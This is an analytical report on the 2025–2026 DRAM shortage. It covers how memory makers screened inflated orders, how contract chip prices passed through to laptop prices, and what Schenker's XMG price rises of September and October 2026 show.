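Another figure from September may exaggerate the shortage. The big memory makers were meeting only about 60% of customer demand, according to the South Korean business daily 이데일리's *'삼전닉스 반등' 걱정된다면 보세요…AI 우려 무색 '주문 폭주'* (2026). If demand exceeded supply by 10%, as in KB's forecast, chip makers could meet about 91% of it. The two figures cover different years and may define demand differently, but padded orders could also explain part of the difference between them.

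For PC makers, the planned cuts in supply matter as much as the growth in demand. TrendForce reported in November that memory makers had tentatively decided to reduce PC DRAM supply in 2027 because of demand from AI. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. This estimate probably refers to the supply left for buyers outside the favoured server contracts rather than to total output, since the factories were still running and the companies were trying to expand.

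A rough calculation supports this reading. Simon Chen, chairman of the module maker Adata, said that HBM and AI servers could take nearly 70% of DRAM output in 2027, Notebookcheck reported. If the share for HBM and servers rises from 51% to 70% of a fixed output, the share for everyone else falls from 49% to 30%, a cut of almost two fifths. Growth in total output would make the cut smaller, and Chen's company sells memory modules and benefits when customers expect a shortage. Still, PC makers who believed such forecasts had good reason to stock up, and their purchases should not be treated as a separate cause of the shortage, because they would have had little to fear without competition from servers.

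TrendForce's *DDR5 Retail Prices Pullback Amid Market Correction* (2026) reported that retail memory prices fell sharply in the United States and China at the end of March 2026, amid debate about TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data that AI models keep in memory. Contract trends remained stable, according to industry sources, and contract prices continued to rise into the summer. If speculative buying had been the main support for memory prices, the fall in retail prices should have spread to contracts. This is only a partial test, but speculation seems to have affected the price of a single module in a shop more than the price of chips for a laptop factory.

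### How chip makers screened orders

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron thought some orders were inflated, so they asked buyers about their end customers. TrendForce, citing Nikkei, reported these questions on 30 January 2026. A chip maker that knows the end customer can compare the order with that customer's plans and notice when two buyers are ordering for the same server or laptop project.

This shows that the big three took the problem seriously, but not how many orders they rejected. In February, TrendForce forecast that contract prices would nearly double in the first quarter, so either most of the demand was real or the checks missed many inflated orders. The same January report mentions manufacturers buying old stock from company warehouses and removing the memory chips to mount them on new circuit boards. Reusing chips is slow and risks poor quality, so manufacturers probably wouldn't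 do it for chips they didn't need. This suggests that at least part of the shortage was real.

During 2026, prepayments and deposits began to screen out some duplicate orders. In May, TrendForce reported that large cloud companies and PC makers were seeking long-term agreements with prepayments. Notebookcheck, citing DIGITIMES, reported that the chip makers had told buyers their quotas for 2027 output and in many cases required deposits. A deposit makes it expensive to place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the extras later.

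Long contracts let buyers reserve memory they may never need. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports that AI and cloud companies were signing agreements of three to five years, which covered up to 70% of the memory makers' capacity. A cloud company that reserves too much of next year's output leaves less for other buyers, much as if it had filled a warehouse, but its accounts show no extra inventory.

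Distributors also rationed supply. In November 2026 a Japanese electronics distributor stopped accepting new customers because it couldn't fully supply its existing ones, according to Wang's *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double* (2026). Favouring existing customers limits opportunistic orders, but it also shuts out a small builder that genuinely needs memory and whose usual supplier has run out.

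### Government attention

By summer 2026 the price rises had become a political issue. Yu (2026), in *AI memory boom turns price hikes into antitrust flashpoint across supply chain*, described them as a competition issue for the whole supply chain, while device makers faced both higher costs and price wars. An industry group that includes SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron was already lobbying against government intervention in domestic memory supply. The group argued that intervention would make matters worse and proposed tax deductions on consumer electronics instead (Morales, 2026, *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention*).

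Both disputes were about the chip makers' prices and supply rather than stockpiling by their customers. Competition law applies mainly to sellers who collude or abuse their power. Samsung and Hynix, both memory makers, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices. A PC maker that decides on its own to buy eight weeks of chips instead of four normally breaks no competition rule. A tax deduction for consumers would make laptops more affordable, but it would not increase the supply of memory and could support demand during the shortage.

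### Order cuts in autumn 2026

Cancelled orders should help distinguish hoarding from real demand. If buyers have padded their orders, they will cancel some when supply loosens or prices stop rising, even if their own sales are steady. If the demand is real, other buyers will take any chips a customer gives up.

Something close to this test took place in the server market. From early in the fourth quarter of 2026, some Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for server DRAM, except for volumes under long-term contracts. North American companies quickly took the memory, according to *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026). That is what one would expect if many buyers were still short of memory, but the result is not conclusive because these companies may have stockpiled some of it.

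Stockpiling seems to have been a larger part of demand for NAND than for DRAM, at least among Chinese cloud companies. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reported on 30 November that these companies had cut their 2027 orders for server SSDs by more than North American customers had added. The Chinese companies were struggling to get AI processors and were earning money from AI more slowly than they had hoped, but they also had high stocks. TrendForce lowered its forecast for the fourth-quarter rise in NAND contract prices from 15–20% to 8–13%, and expected a small fall in early 2027.

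DRAM buying did slow slightly in the same weeks. In 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), published on 27 November, TrendForce said companies were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 because changes in US policy might delay data centres and Nvidia might change how it helps to finance smaller AI cloud companies. It added that international tensions could also affect the flow of advanced chips. These reasons all concern future AI spending rather than surplus memory at PC makers. The analyst Jim Handy of Objective Analysis likewise told Lee (2026), in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*, that memory prices could return to their 2024 levels if the big cloud companies cut back.

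Spot prices showed little sign that hoarders were selling their stocks. On 27 November the average spot price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip was $42.71, down 0.95% from the previous trading day, and a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33, down 0.71%, according to 권. The DDR4 price was still about 55% above the $27.50 reported for October, apparently a contract price. If PC makers and module makers had been selling off surplus chips, the premium for immediate delivery should have shrunk or disappeared.

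The late-November reports barely cover PC makers, so TrendForce's release of 11 November remains the best evidence on them. Some PC makers were planning to adjust their memory purchases for the fourth quarter and possibly the first quarter of 2027, and some had begun renegotiating the mix of products they would take in 2027. They were already buying only the SSDs they needed for production, and TrendForce expected contract prices for those drives to rise by less than 5%. It expected PC DRAM prices to rise by 13–18%, a smaller rise than in the previous quarter.

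SSD makers faced PC customers who could refuse higher prices, and Chinese suppliers who offered lower ones. DRAM makers had less reason to concede on price because, as TrendForce noted, they were under little pressure to find buyers for the capacity involved. This also makes it harder to judge the effect of stockpiling from what happens to prices after PC makers cancel orders. If they cancelled a large part of their DRAM orders in 2027, chip makers could use the wafers for server memory, and the price of PC memory might barely fall even if the cancelled orders had been pure stockpiling.

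## How dearer chips raise the price of a laptop

Whatever part stockpiling played in the price rises, PC makers had to pay the higher prices and then decide how much to charge their own customers. A module maker mounts the memory chip on a board, or the PC maker solders it directly into the laptop, and the finished laptop then goes to a distributor or shop. Each company adds costs unrelated to memory, so the percentage increase shrinks at each stage. The increase in dollars doesn't necessarily shrink, and it grows if each company adds its usual percentage markup.

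### Contract prices in 2025 and 2026

Contract prices were still falling when 2025 began. TrendForce's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board* (2024) forecast a drop of 8–13% for the first quarter, partly because notebook makers had stocked up early for fear of US import tariffs. In March, TrendForce (2025) expected prices to fall by up to 5% more in the second quarter. In April, the United States suspended its new tariffs on most countries for 90 days. Buyers and suppliers hurried to complete shipments before the suspension ended, and TrendForce's *U.S. Tariffs Spurs Surge in Stockpiling* (2025) predicted that prices would rise instead.

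The table gives TrendForce's figures for conventional DRAM. The index starts at 100 in the second quarter of 2025 and uses the midpoint of each later range.

| Quarter | Change from previous quarter | Kind of figure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −8% to −13% | Forecast | – |
| Q2 2025 | −5% to 0%, later changed to a rise | Forecast | 100 |
| Q3 2025 | +10% to +15% | Forecast | 113 |
| Q4 2025 | +45% to +50% | Outcome | 166 |
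| Q1 2026 | +93% to +98% | Outcome | 324 |
| Q2 2026 | +58% to +63% | Forecast | 521 |
| Q3 2026 | +13% to +18% | Forecast | 601 |
| Q4 2026 | +10% to +15% | Forecast | 677 |

The late 2025 figures come from DQIndia's *Transition between DRAM generations drives diverging 3Q25 price trends* and I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. The 2026 figures come from TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) and *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

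By the third quarter of 2026, the index is about six times its starting level, matching the sixfold rise in laptop memory prices. Using the low end of every range instead gives 5.5 times, and using the high end gives 6.6 times.

In the third quarter of 2025 TrendForce expected PC DRAM prices to rise by only 8–13%, a little less than those of conventional DRAM as a whole. PC makers then shipped more machines than expected at the end of the year and ran short of memory. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) reported that even the largest brands, which had secured allocations, were running down their stocks. It forecast that PC DRAM prices would more than double in one quarter and that prices of soldered LPDDR5X memory would rise by about 90%.

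TrendForce forecast that PC DRAM prices would rise 13–18% in the fourth quarter of 2026, again above the average. 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026) took the figure from a social media post, but TrendForce gave the same range in its 11 November release.

A rise of 13–18% is smaller in percentage terms than the increases of the previous winter, but it can add more dollars to the price. If a module cost $50 in mid-2025 and followed the index, the surge of 45–50% in the fourth quarter of 2025 added about $27. A rise of 13–18% a year later adds about $47, because it applies to a price that is already six times as high.

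TrendForce attributed the slowdown partly to what PC makers could afford, writing in July that PC and smartphone customers were reaching their limit. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* mentioned their limited ability to absorb further increases, and Evertiq reported a similar remark in December. Prices still kept rising, so the limit seems to slow the increases but not stop them, because chip makers can sell to server customers instead.

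A PC maker may also have to set its laptop prices before it knows what its memory will cost. TrendForce reported that on 29 October 2025, a month into the fourth quarter, buyers and sellers were still negotiating that quarter's final contract prices. Its *DRAM Contract Price Jul. 2026* (2026) described a stalemate in the talks for the third quarter of 2026.

### From the chip to the parts bill

Suppose the $50 module consists of $40 for DRAM chips, $5 for the board and assembly, and $5 for the module maker, a 10% margin. If the price of the chips rises sixfold to $240, the module will cost $250 if its maker still takes $5, or about $272 if it still takes 10%. The module's price rises by 400–444%, less than the 500% rise for the chips, but the PC maker pays $200 to $222 more per module, which is at least the full $200 increase in the cost of the chips.

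Module makers did well at first. Their DRAM revenue grew by 59% in 2025, to $21.2 billion, after growing by 7% in 2024, according to TrendForce. But in July 2026 the firm reported that chip makers were allotting drastically fewer chips to module makers. The chips they did get may also have risen in price faster than TrendForce had forecast. *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (TrendForce, 2026) cites Adata's Simon Chen for an announced DRAM price increase of 20–30% in the third quarter. TrendForce called this broadly in line with its own forecast of 13–18%, although the two ranges don't overlap.

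Chen has a commercial interest in such forecasts, so the figure may be too high. But module makers plausibly paid more than the average, since price ceilings came to cover nearly half of the volume in that average. If so, a small system builder that buys its memory from a module maker would face steeper increases than a brand with its own contract.

Besides memory, a laptop's parts include a processor, an SSD, a screen, a battery and a main board, and several of these also became more expensive. TrendForce's forecasts imply that NAND contract prices roughly tripled over the first three quarters of 2026, which raised the cost of SSDs. TrendForce's *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up* reported that Intel had raised the prices of some entry-level and older laptop processors by more than 15% and planned further increases for better models.

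Processor makers were short of capacity, much as memory makers were, because chip factories gave priority to high-performance computing. TrendForce's *Dual Pressure from Rising CPU and Memory Prices* added that the prices of circuit boards, batteries and power-management chips were also rising, partly because of the cost of copper and lithium battery materials. Each of these prices rose less than those of memory or processors.

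### Why shop prices lag behind

Laptops in a shop contain memory that the manufacturer bought months earlier. If a PC maker holds as much stock as Asus did in September 2025 and uses its oldest parts first, it sells a laptop about four months after buying the memory chips inside.

The contract price index gives a rough idea of how much this delay saved PC makers. A laptop sold in mid-February 2026 would have contained memory bought in mid-October 2025, at about half the contract price when the laptop was sold. The figure would have been 62% for a laptop sold in mid-May and 87% for one sold in mid-August. Old stock therefore protected PC makers most when prices were rising fastest, and only a little once the increases slowed.

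TrendForce put the change slightly later than the four-month estimate. In July 2026 it expected notebook prices to rise across the board as laptops built with costlier parts replaced those in stock. In October, 蘇 reported TrendForce's forecast that this replacement would happen in the fourth quarter and hold back sales. Early buying could explain the difference. A PC maker that filled its warehouse in the first quarter of 2026, when the index was at 324, could still have had cheap memory in September.

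Because of the same delay, the cost of the memory in newly sold laptops would keep rising for about four months after contract prices stopped rising.

### Pricing by purchase cost or replacement cost

A PC maker can base the price of a laptop on what it paid for the parts or on what it would cost to replace them. If it uses the replacement cost, it can raise prices before its cheap memory runs out.

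Suppose a builder has 100 modules that cost $50 each. The price jumps to $150, and the builder buys another 100, so it has paid an average of $100 per module. The rest of the laptop's price, including the builder's profit, is $800.

If the builder prices by average purchase cost, it charges $900 for each of the 200 laptops and collects $20,000 for memory, which is what it paid. But 200 new modules cost $30,000 at the current price, so the builder can buy only 133 with the $20,000. If it prices by replacement cost, it charges $950 per laptop and collects $30,000 for memory, enough to replace all 200 modules. It also makes an extra $10,000 on modules it bought before the increase.

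Economists would usually say that replacement cost is the right basis for pricing, though customers may regard that $10,000 as profiteering. A builder that puts a module into a laptop gives up the chance to sell it for $150 or to avoid buying another one. A small builder has a more pressing reason to use replacement cost. If it prices by purchase cost while memory keeps getting more expensive, it needs extra cash for every new batch and may have to shrink if it can't find the money.

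A large brand with cheap stock can afford to delay raising its prices, and may want to do so to win customers from rivals that raise theirs. TrendForce described something similar in its September 2026 report on the notebook market. It expected brands to keep shipping aggressively, helped by competition for market share and by parts they had bought at lower prices. It wrote that early purchases could temporarily cushion both retail prices and gross margins.

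This suggests that the big brands based their prices at least partly on purchase cost. If they had all used replacement cost, shop prices would have followed contract prices almost at once, and TrendForce would have had no reason in July to expect a general increase caused by rises in part prices months before. A builder with little stock has less choice because its purchase and replacement costs are nearly the same. It has to change its prices whenever its suppliers do, and Schenker raised its laptop prices twice within weeks.

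### TrendForce's $900 laptop

TrendForce estimated the effect of higher chip prices on a mainstream laptop that had a list price of $900 in the first quarter of 2025. The processor, DRAM and SSD then made up about 45% of the cost of its parts. DRAM and the SSD accounted for about 15%, which leaves about 30% for the processor, the top of the 15–30% range that TrendForce gives for processors in laptops generally.

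TrendForce projected in March 2026 that the three parts' share of the bill could climb to 58%, and in September it reported a share of 68% for the third quarter. If the whole bill was 100 at the start, the other parts cost 55. If they still cost 55 but now make up only 32% of the bill, the whole bill has risen to 55 divided by 0.32, or about 172.

| | Early 2025 | March 2026 projection | Third quarter of 2026 |
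|---|---|---|---|
| Share of processor, DRAM and SSD | 45% | 58% | 68% |
| Parts bill if other parts stay at 55 | 100 | 131 | 172 |
| Increase in the parts bill | – | 31% | 72% |
| Price increase needed to keep margins, according to TrendForce | – | nearly 40% | about 80% |

To keep the same gross margin, a seller has to raise its price by the same percentage as its costs. TrendForce's price increases are larger than the shares imply, so either the other parts also became more expensive or TrendForce included something else. An 80% increase fits if the other parts rose by about 5%, from 55 to 57.6, which is believable given what TrendForce reported about circuit boards and batteries. Rounding could also explain part of the gap. The March figures fit if the other parts had risen by 5–7%.

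DRAM probably caused at least half of the increase. TrendForce doesn't divide the original 15% between DRAM and the SSD. If DRAM accounted for 8 to 10 points of it, paying six times the price for DRAM adds 40 to 50 points to the bill, out of a total increase of 72 to 80. The SSD and the processor account for most of the rest.

Measuring from the first quarter of 2025 makes the increase look a little larger than it would against a more typical year. TrendForce chose that quarter because memory supply was still stable, but DRAM was also cheap then, and the firm had forecast falling prices for the quarter.

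In February 2026, Gartner (2026), another research firm, forecast much smaller increases. It expected DRAM and SSD prices combined to rise by 130% by the end of the year and PC prices to rise by 17% compared with 2025. If memory and storage make up 15% of the parts bill, a 130% rise in their prices increases the bill by about 20%. Gartner thus assumed, like TrendForce, that PC prices would rise nearly in proportion to costs. The two estimates differ mainly because Gartner expected a smaller rise in memory prices, and by the second quarter DRAM contract prices had risen far more than it forecast.

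### $1,420 or $1,620

TrendForce's 80% figure is the price increase that would keep the gross margin constant, not a forecast of laptop prices. PC makers can stay in business with a smaller increase.

If the parts for the $900 laptop originally cost $650, an 80% rise brings them to $1,170, an increase of $520. The PC maker could raise the laptop's price enough to keep its gross margin percentage, or add only the $520.

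| | Early 2025 | Same gross margin | Only the added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts bill | $650 | $1,170 | $1,170 |
| Price | $900 | $1,620 | $1,420 |
| Left after parts | $250 | $450 | $250 |
| Gross margin | 27.8% | 27.8% | 17.6% |

The buyer pays $200 more if the company protects its percentage margin. Not all of that $200 is a windfall, because some of a PC maker's other costs also rise with the price of the laptop. It has to borrow more to pay for parts, card companies charge a percentage of each sale, and a replacement module under warranty now costs six times as much. But dearer memory doesn't raise the cost of designing the laptop or writing its software. A company that only wants to be as well off as before on each laptop would probably need to charge between $1,420 and $1,620. If it sells fewer laptops, it also has to recover more of its fixed costs from each one.

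These calculations ignore assembly and shipping, treat the PC maker and the shop as one company, and assume that every part costs its current price, with no cheaper stock left. The $650 for parts is also a guess. It affects the other price but not the $1,620, which is 80% more than $900. If the parts had cost $500, the PC maker would have to raise the price by only $400, to $1,300.

Treating the PC maker and the shop separately gives a result in between. Suppose the PC maker originally sold the laptop to a shop for $800. It now raises that price only by its extra cost, to $1,320, while the shop keeps its usual 11% of the selling price. The laptop then costs $1,485 in the shop, although the PC maker earns no more on it than before. Value added tax has a similar effect. In Germany, where the rate is 19%, a €100 increase in a builder's pre-tax price raises what a consumer pays by €119.

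PC makers can also hide part of the increase by selling a weaker laptop. Evertiq reported in October 2026 that brands were fitting smaller SSDs in mainstream models to cut parts costs. Some were also considering GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, according to 蘇. If a laptop still costs $900 but has half the storage, the buyer is getting less for the same money, so price comparisons have to use the same configuration.

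### What determines pass-through

Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that a seller adds to its price. In the example, costs rise by $520, so pass-through is 100% if the price rises by $520 to $1,420, and 138% if it rises by $720 to $1,620.

In an ordinary year, a PC maker might absorb an extra $20 for memory and hardly notice. When the increase is this large, it has to pass much of it on to buyers. To cover the parts bill of $1,170, it must raise its price by at least $270, a pass-through of 52%, and even then it has nothing left for salaries, marketing or the shop.

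Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, set out the general theory. They begin with a market in which many sellers compete and none can influence the price. For a small cost increase, pass-through is then

1 / (1 + D/S)

where D is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and S is the percentage by which sellers expand their output when the price rises by 1%. If sellers can easily produce more or less at the same unit cost, S is very large and pass-through is close to 100%. If output is fixed, S is zero and so is pass-through, because the price depends only on what buyers will pay for the available quantity.

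Both cases occurred during the shortage. In early 2026 some PC makers couldn't build more laptops at any price because they couldn't get the memory, so scarcity could push up laptop prices regardless of what the chips had cost. By autumn TrendForce saw weak demand as a greater threat to the notebook market than missing parts. A PC maker that can get enough parts can adjust its output fairly freely, and the theory predicts high pass-through in that case.

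Real PC makers have some power over their prices. If unit costs are constant and the sellers' market power doesn't change with output, Weyl and Fabinger's formula becomes

1 / (1 + θ/s)

Here θ measures market power, from 0 for perfect competition to 1 for a monopoly, and s describes how buyers' sensitivity changes as the price rises. When demand is a straight line, s equals 1 and a monopolist passes on half of a cost increase. Four equal companies that each decide how many identical laptops to make have a θ of one quarter, so they pass on 80%. More competition brings the figure closer to 100% because it keeps prices near costs, which leaves companies little margin to absorb an increase.

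If unit costs are constant, the share of a cost increase that PC makers pass on depends on how customers' price sensitivity changes as laptops get more expensive, not on how sensitive they are to begin with. If many consumers have a budget of $1,000, a company loses a lot of sales by charging more and will try to stay below that price. If price-sensitive consumers drop out early and leave mostly businesses that need laptops for their staff, the company can raise prices further with less risk. Then s can be negative and pass-through can exceed 100%. Keeping the same gross margin is the most profitable policy only in the special case where a 1% price rise always drives away the same percentage of buyers.

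TrendForce reported in July 2026 that business laptops were the main support for notebook demand. This suggests higher pass-through for business laptops than for cheap consumer ones, whose buyers are more likely to keep their old machine for another year. The formulas are only a rough guide, though, because they describe small cost changes, and an 80% increase in the parts bill can change which laptops a company sells and who buys them.

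Pass-through also depends on whether a company's rivals face the same cost increase. In the model with four equal companies and straight-line demand, the market price rises 80 cents if every company's unit cost rises by a dollar. If only one company's unit cost rises by a dollar, the price rises 20 cents, because the other three have no added cost to recover and can take some of its sales.

DRAM became more expensive for all PC makers, but not equally. In *Revises Down 2026 Global Notebook Shipments to a 5.4% YoY Decline* (2025), TrendForce considered Apple and Lenovo better placed than other brands because of their supply chains, product ranges and pricing strategies. It also expected the largest brands to get Intel processors at better prices and with steadier supply, while smaller brands faced higher costs.

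Suppose costs rise by $400 per laptop for three companies and by $520 for a fourth, smaller one. In the same model, the common $400 raises the price by $320, and the small company's additional $120 raises it by another $24, for a total of $344. The three larger companies each lose $56 of margin per laptop, and the small one loses $176. If each had started with a margin of $250 per laptop, the small company would have $74 left.

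The model overstates the small company's problem because it assumes that all laptops are identical. A builder with unusual laptops or loyal customers can pass on more of its own costs. Still, a company that buys memory on worse terms than its rivals can recover the increase they all face much more easily than the extra amount it pays.

### Whether prices fall as fast as they rise

Old stock should delay price cuts just as it delays price increases. In the earlier example, suppose memory falls from $150 back to $50 while the builder still has 100 modules bought at $150, and it then buys another 100 at $50. If it prices by average purchase cost, it charges $900 per laptop, while a rival with no expensive stock can charge $850. The builder must either match that price and lose $10,000 on its modules or keep charging $900 and lose customers.

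A seller would prefer to base laptop prices on the chips' replacement cost while chip prices rise and on their purchase cost while chip prices fall. Laptop prices would then rise immediately but fall late. How long a PC maker can do this depends on its competitors, particularly whether one has used up its stock and can start buying chips at the lower price.

Prices tend to react faster to cost increases than to cost cuts. *Prices Rise Faster than They Fall* (Peltzman, 2000) found this pattern in more than two thirds of the 77 consumer goods and 165 producer goods it examined. On average, the immediate reaction to a cost increase was at least twice as strong as the reaction to a cut, and the difference lasted at least five to eight months. Surprisingly, the gap was no larger where Peltzman's indicators suggested high inventory costs or weak competition. It was larger where goods passed through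 many small wholesalers, and smaller where the cost of the input fluctuated a lot. This evidence doesn't settle how large the gap would be for laptops, because memory prices have always fluctuated but many PCs reach buyers through distributors.

Long-term agreements could also slow the fall. 蘇 mentions agreements for server DRAM that keep the price within a range. If PC makers have signed similar ones, they may have to keep paying the minimum after the market price drops below it. PC makers could also respond to cheaper memory by putting the larger SSDs back into their laptops without changing the price.

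Contract prices haven't yet fallen enough to test any of this, and TrendForce doesn't expect them to in 2027. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), the firm forecast increases of 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% for the four quarters of 2027, which would leave DRAM about 19% more expensive at the end of the year than at the start.

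## Schenker's laptop price rises of September and October 2026

Schenker Technologies, a small system builder in Leipzig, Germany, raised its laptop prices on 18 September 2026 and announced a second round on 2 October. It also published its cost figures, which allow some of the reasoning about costs and prices to be checked against a real company.

Schenker sells PCs under two brands, XMG and Schenker. Customers order from bestware.com, Schenker Technologies' own online shop, which the company describes as the centre of its consumer business. Bestware describes XMG, which dates from 2009, as a brand for high-end gaming machines. Customers choose the processor, graphics chip, memory and drive, and the company assembles the PC in-house. Each model has a starting price for its basic configuration and a surcharge for each better part, so Schenker can raise either.

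XMG advertised the APEX 17, a 17.3-inch gaming laptop, in summer 2026 from €2,249, including 19% value added tax (VAT). For that price the buyer got 32 GB of DDR5 on two SO-DIMMs, a 1-terabyte SSD and an Nvidia RTX 5060 graphics chip. The laptop can take two 64 GB modules, but because of the shortage bestware was temporarily selling 48 GB modules instead, which reduced the maximum memory from 128 GB to 96 GB.

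### The rise of 18 September

Schenker explained its new prices in a running thread on the forum of the German technology site ComputerBase. It also announced them on Reddit, according to TechRadar's *'This is no longer just about RAM and SSDs'*. ComputerBase also published the fullest news account, Ernicke's *Notebook-Preise steigen*. All of the coverage relies on Schenker's own statements.

Most current XMG and Schenker laptops became more expensive, usually by €100–150. The price of the Schenker Key 18 Pro rose the most, by €300. Schenker did not change the starting prices of the XMG Evo, Schenker Connect, Schenker Element and Schenker Work series. It also kept the starting price of the XMG Neo 16, which it had introduced only in late August, but charged €120 more for the version with Nvidia's RTX 5090.

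On two models the surcharge for an RTX 5070 fell slightly, though by less than the starting price rose. The surcharge covers the difference in cost between the basic graphics chip and the RTX 5070, so it can fall even when both chips become more expensive. For example, if the basic chip goes up by €60 and the RTX 5070 by €40, the surcharge can fall by €20.

### The second rise two weeks later

On 2 October Schenker said the memory market had tightened markedly again within a few weeks, and it also blamed the euro's movement against the dollar. According to Ernicke, starting prices were €70–350 higher than in early September, and only some Schenker-brand models still cost the same. The XMG Evo and Neo 16, whose starting prices had not changed in the first round, must therefore have gone up in the second.

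Over both rounds, the APEX 17 and the APEX 16 MAX, each with 32 GB of memory, had gone up by €350, and the APEX 16 with 32 GB by €300. The faster Ryzen 9 9955HX processor cost another €40 on both APEX 16 models.

If the APEX 17 still cost €2,249 in early September, its new price was €2,599, an increase of about 16%. Most of that probably came in the October round, which added €200–250 if the September round added the usual €100–150. The Key 18 Pro, by contrast, had already gone up by €300 in September. Since no model's total increase exceeded €350, the October round added at most €50 to its price.

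Cheaper models may have had smaller percentage increases too. In March 2026 bestware listed a 14-inch laptop from €1,129, and a €70 rise would be about 6% of that. But the cheapest configuration often has less memory, so the increase may be larger for a customer who orders 32 GB.

Schenker's figures compare starting prices, so they leave out the effect of discounts. Until 20 July, XMG advertised reductions of 12–20% on many laptops at bestware, including the APEX 16 MAX. If that model had the same list price as the APEX 17, a buyer in July would have paid about €1,979 with 12% off. In October, without a discount, the same laptop would have cost €2,599, or 31% more, although its list price had risen by only 16%.

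### How Schenker measured the sixfold rise

Schenker measured the rise in laptop memory prices using Geizhals, a price-comparison site. It chose three DDR5 SO-DIMMs that were still widely available and compared the lowest shop price for each in every month with its price in July 2025. By September 2026 the prices had risen almost sixfold, according to Ernicke. Schenker said its own purchase prices had risen by a similar proportion.

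*DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months* (Morales, 2026) gets the period slightly wrong, since July 2025 to September 2026 is about fourteen months. TrendForce had forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise 10–15% in the third quarter of 2025. If the price of the three modules rose that much between July and September 2025, it reached about 5.2–5.5 times its September 2025 level over the next twelve months, rather than six times. TechRadar's *The RAM crisis is getting worse* similarly put DDR5 at 5.5 times its price before the crisis.

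ComputerBase's index of German retail prices for desktop memory, hard disks and SSDs starts in mid-September 2025. All three categories reached new highs in mid-August 2026, according to Günsch in *Speicherpreise im Check*. Ernicke reports that a month later, the desktop memory kits in the index cost on average 370% more than a year before, and the SSDs 129% more. Memory kits therefore cost 4.7 times as much as a year before, which is clearly below Schenker's figure.

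The later starting date explains part of the gap. If desktop kits had also become 10–15% more expensive between July and mid-September 2025, they would have cost 5.2–5.4 times as much as in July. The rest probably comes from the choice of products. Desktop kits often have metal heat spreaders and faster, more carefully selected chips. These add to the price but don't become six times as expensive when ordinary DRAM does. SO-DIMMs are plainer, so their price depends more on the price of the chips.

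Three products are also a small sample. If two of the modules had risen fivefold in price and the third eightfold, the average increase would still be sixfold. But choosing modules that were still widely available may have understated the increase, because scarcer modules had probably risen further.

The sixfold rise is surprisingly high for a module, even a plain one. In the earlier example, a sixfold rise in chip prices made the module only 5 to 5.4 times as expensive. Either module makers paid more for their chips than the average contract price implies, or someone between the chip factory and the shop increased their margin. The first explanation is plausible because TrendForce reported that module makers were receiving drastically fewer chips, but scarcity also makes it easier for sellers to increase their margins.

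Schenker's statement about its own purchase prices is better evidence of what it pays than shop prices are, since the company presumably buys in larger quantities than someone ordering two modules. The claim is believable, because TrendForce's contract figures imply roughly the same sixfold rise and a builder of Schenker's size is unlikely to get better terms than the large brands. Schenker also published a chart of what it had paid for components since June 2025, but outsiders can't check it against invoices.

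### What the memory in a 32 GB laptop now costs

Converting the sixfold rise into euros requires the mid-2025 price of 32 GB of memory. Notebookcheck reported in June 2026 that the cheapest 32 GB DDR5 kit had cost $80–120 a year earlier. These were probably desktop kits, but the cheapest ones contain much the same chips as SO-DIMMs.

Prices from Framework, an American maker of repairable laptops, give a higher starting point. Framework charged $40 for an 8 GB laptop module in September 2025, according to *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes*, an Ars Technica article from February 2026, so four modules would have cost $160. That figure is best treated as an upper limit because it is what Framework charged its customers and dates from two months after Schenker's starting point.

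The table converts these prices at $1.17 to the euro, about the July 2025 rate, and is based on the assumption that each rose sixfold in euros. American prices exclude sales tax, so German VAT has to be added.

| Price of 32 GB in 2025 | In euros, before tax | At six times the price | Increase before tax | Increase with 19% VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | €68 | €410 | €342 | €407 |
| $120 | €103 | €615 | €513 | €610 |
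| $160 (Framework) | €137 | €821 | €684 | €814 |

The lower end seems most realistic. Notebookcheck put the cheapest kit at about $439 on 15 June 2026, up from $375 less than two weeks before. If the price then rose another 15%, about what TrendForce forecast for contract prices in the third quarter, the kit would have cost about $505 by September. Dividing that by six gives a starting price of about $84.

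Memory therefore added roughly €400–600 to the price of a laptop with 32 GB between July 2025 and September 2026, if Schenker passed on the increase without a markup. Schenker probably pays less than the shop price for its modules, which would lower both ends of the range. But the range excludes the SSD. If a 1-terabyte drive cost €50 before tax in 2025, which is a guess, a 129% increase adds another €77 with VAT.

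### How this compares with the price rises

The €350 increase on the APEX 17 is less than the estimated €400–600 increase for memory, but the two figures cover different periods, so they don't show that Schenker absorbed the difference. The memory increase is measured from July 2025, while the increase in the October price list is measured from early September 2026, when memory was already several times as expensive as before the shortage.

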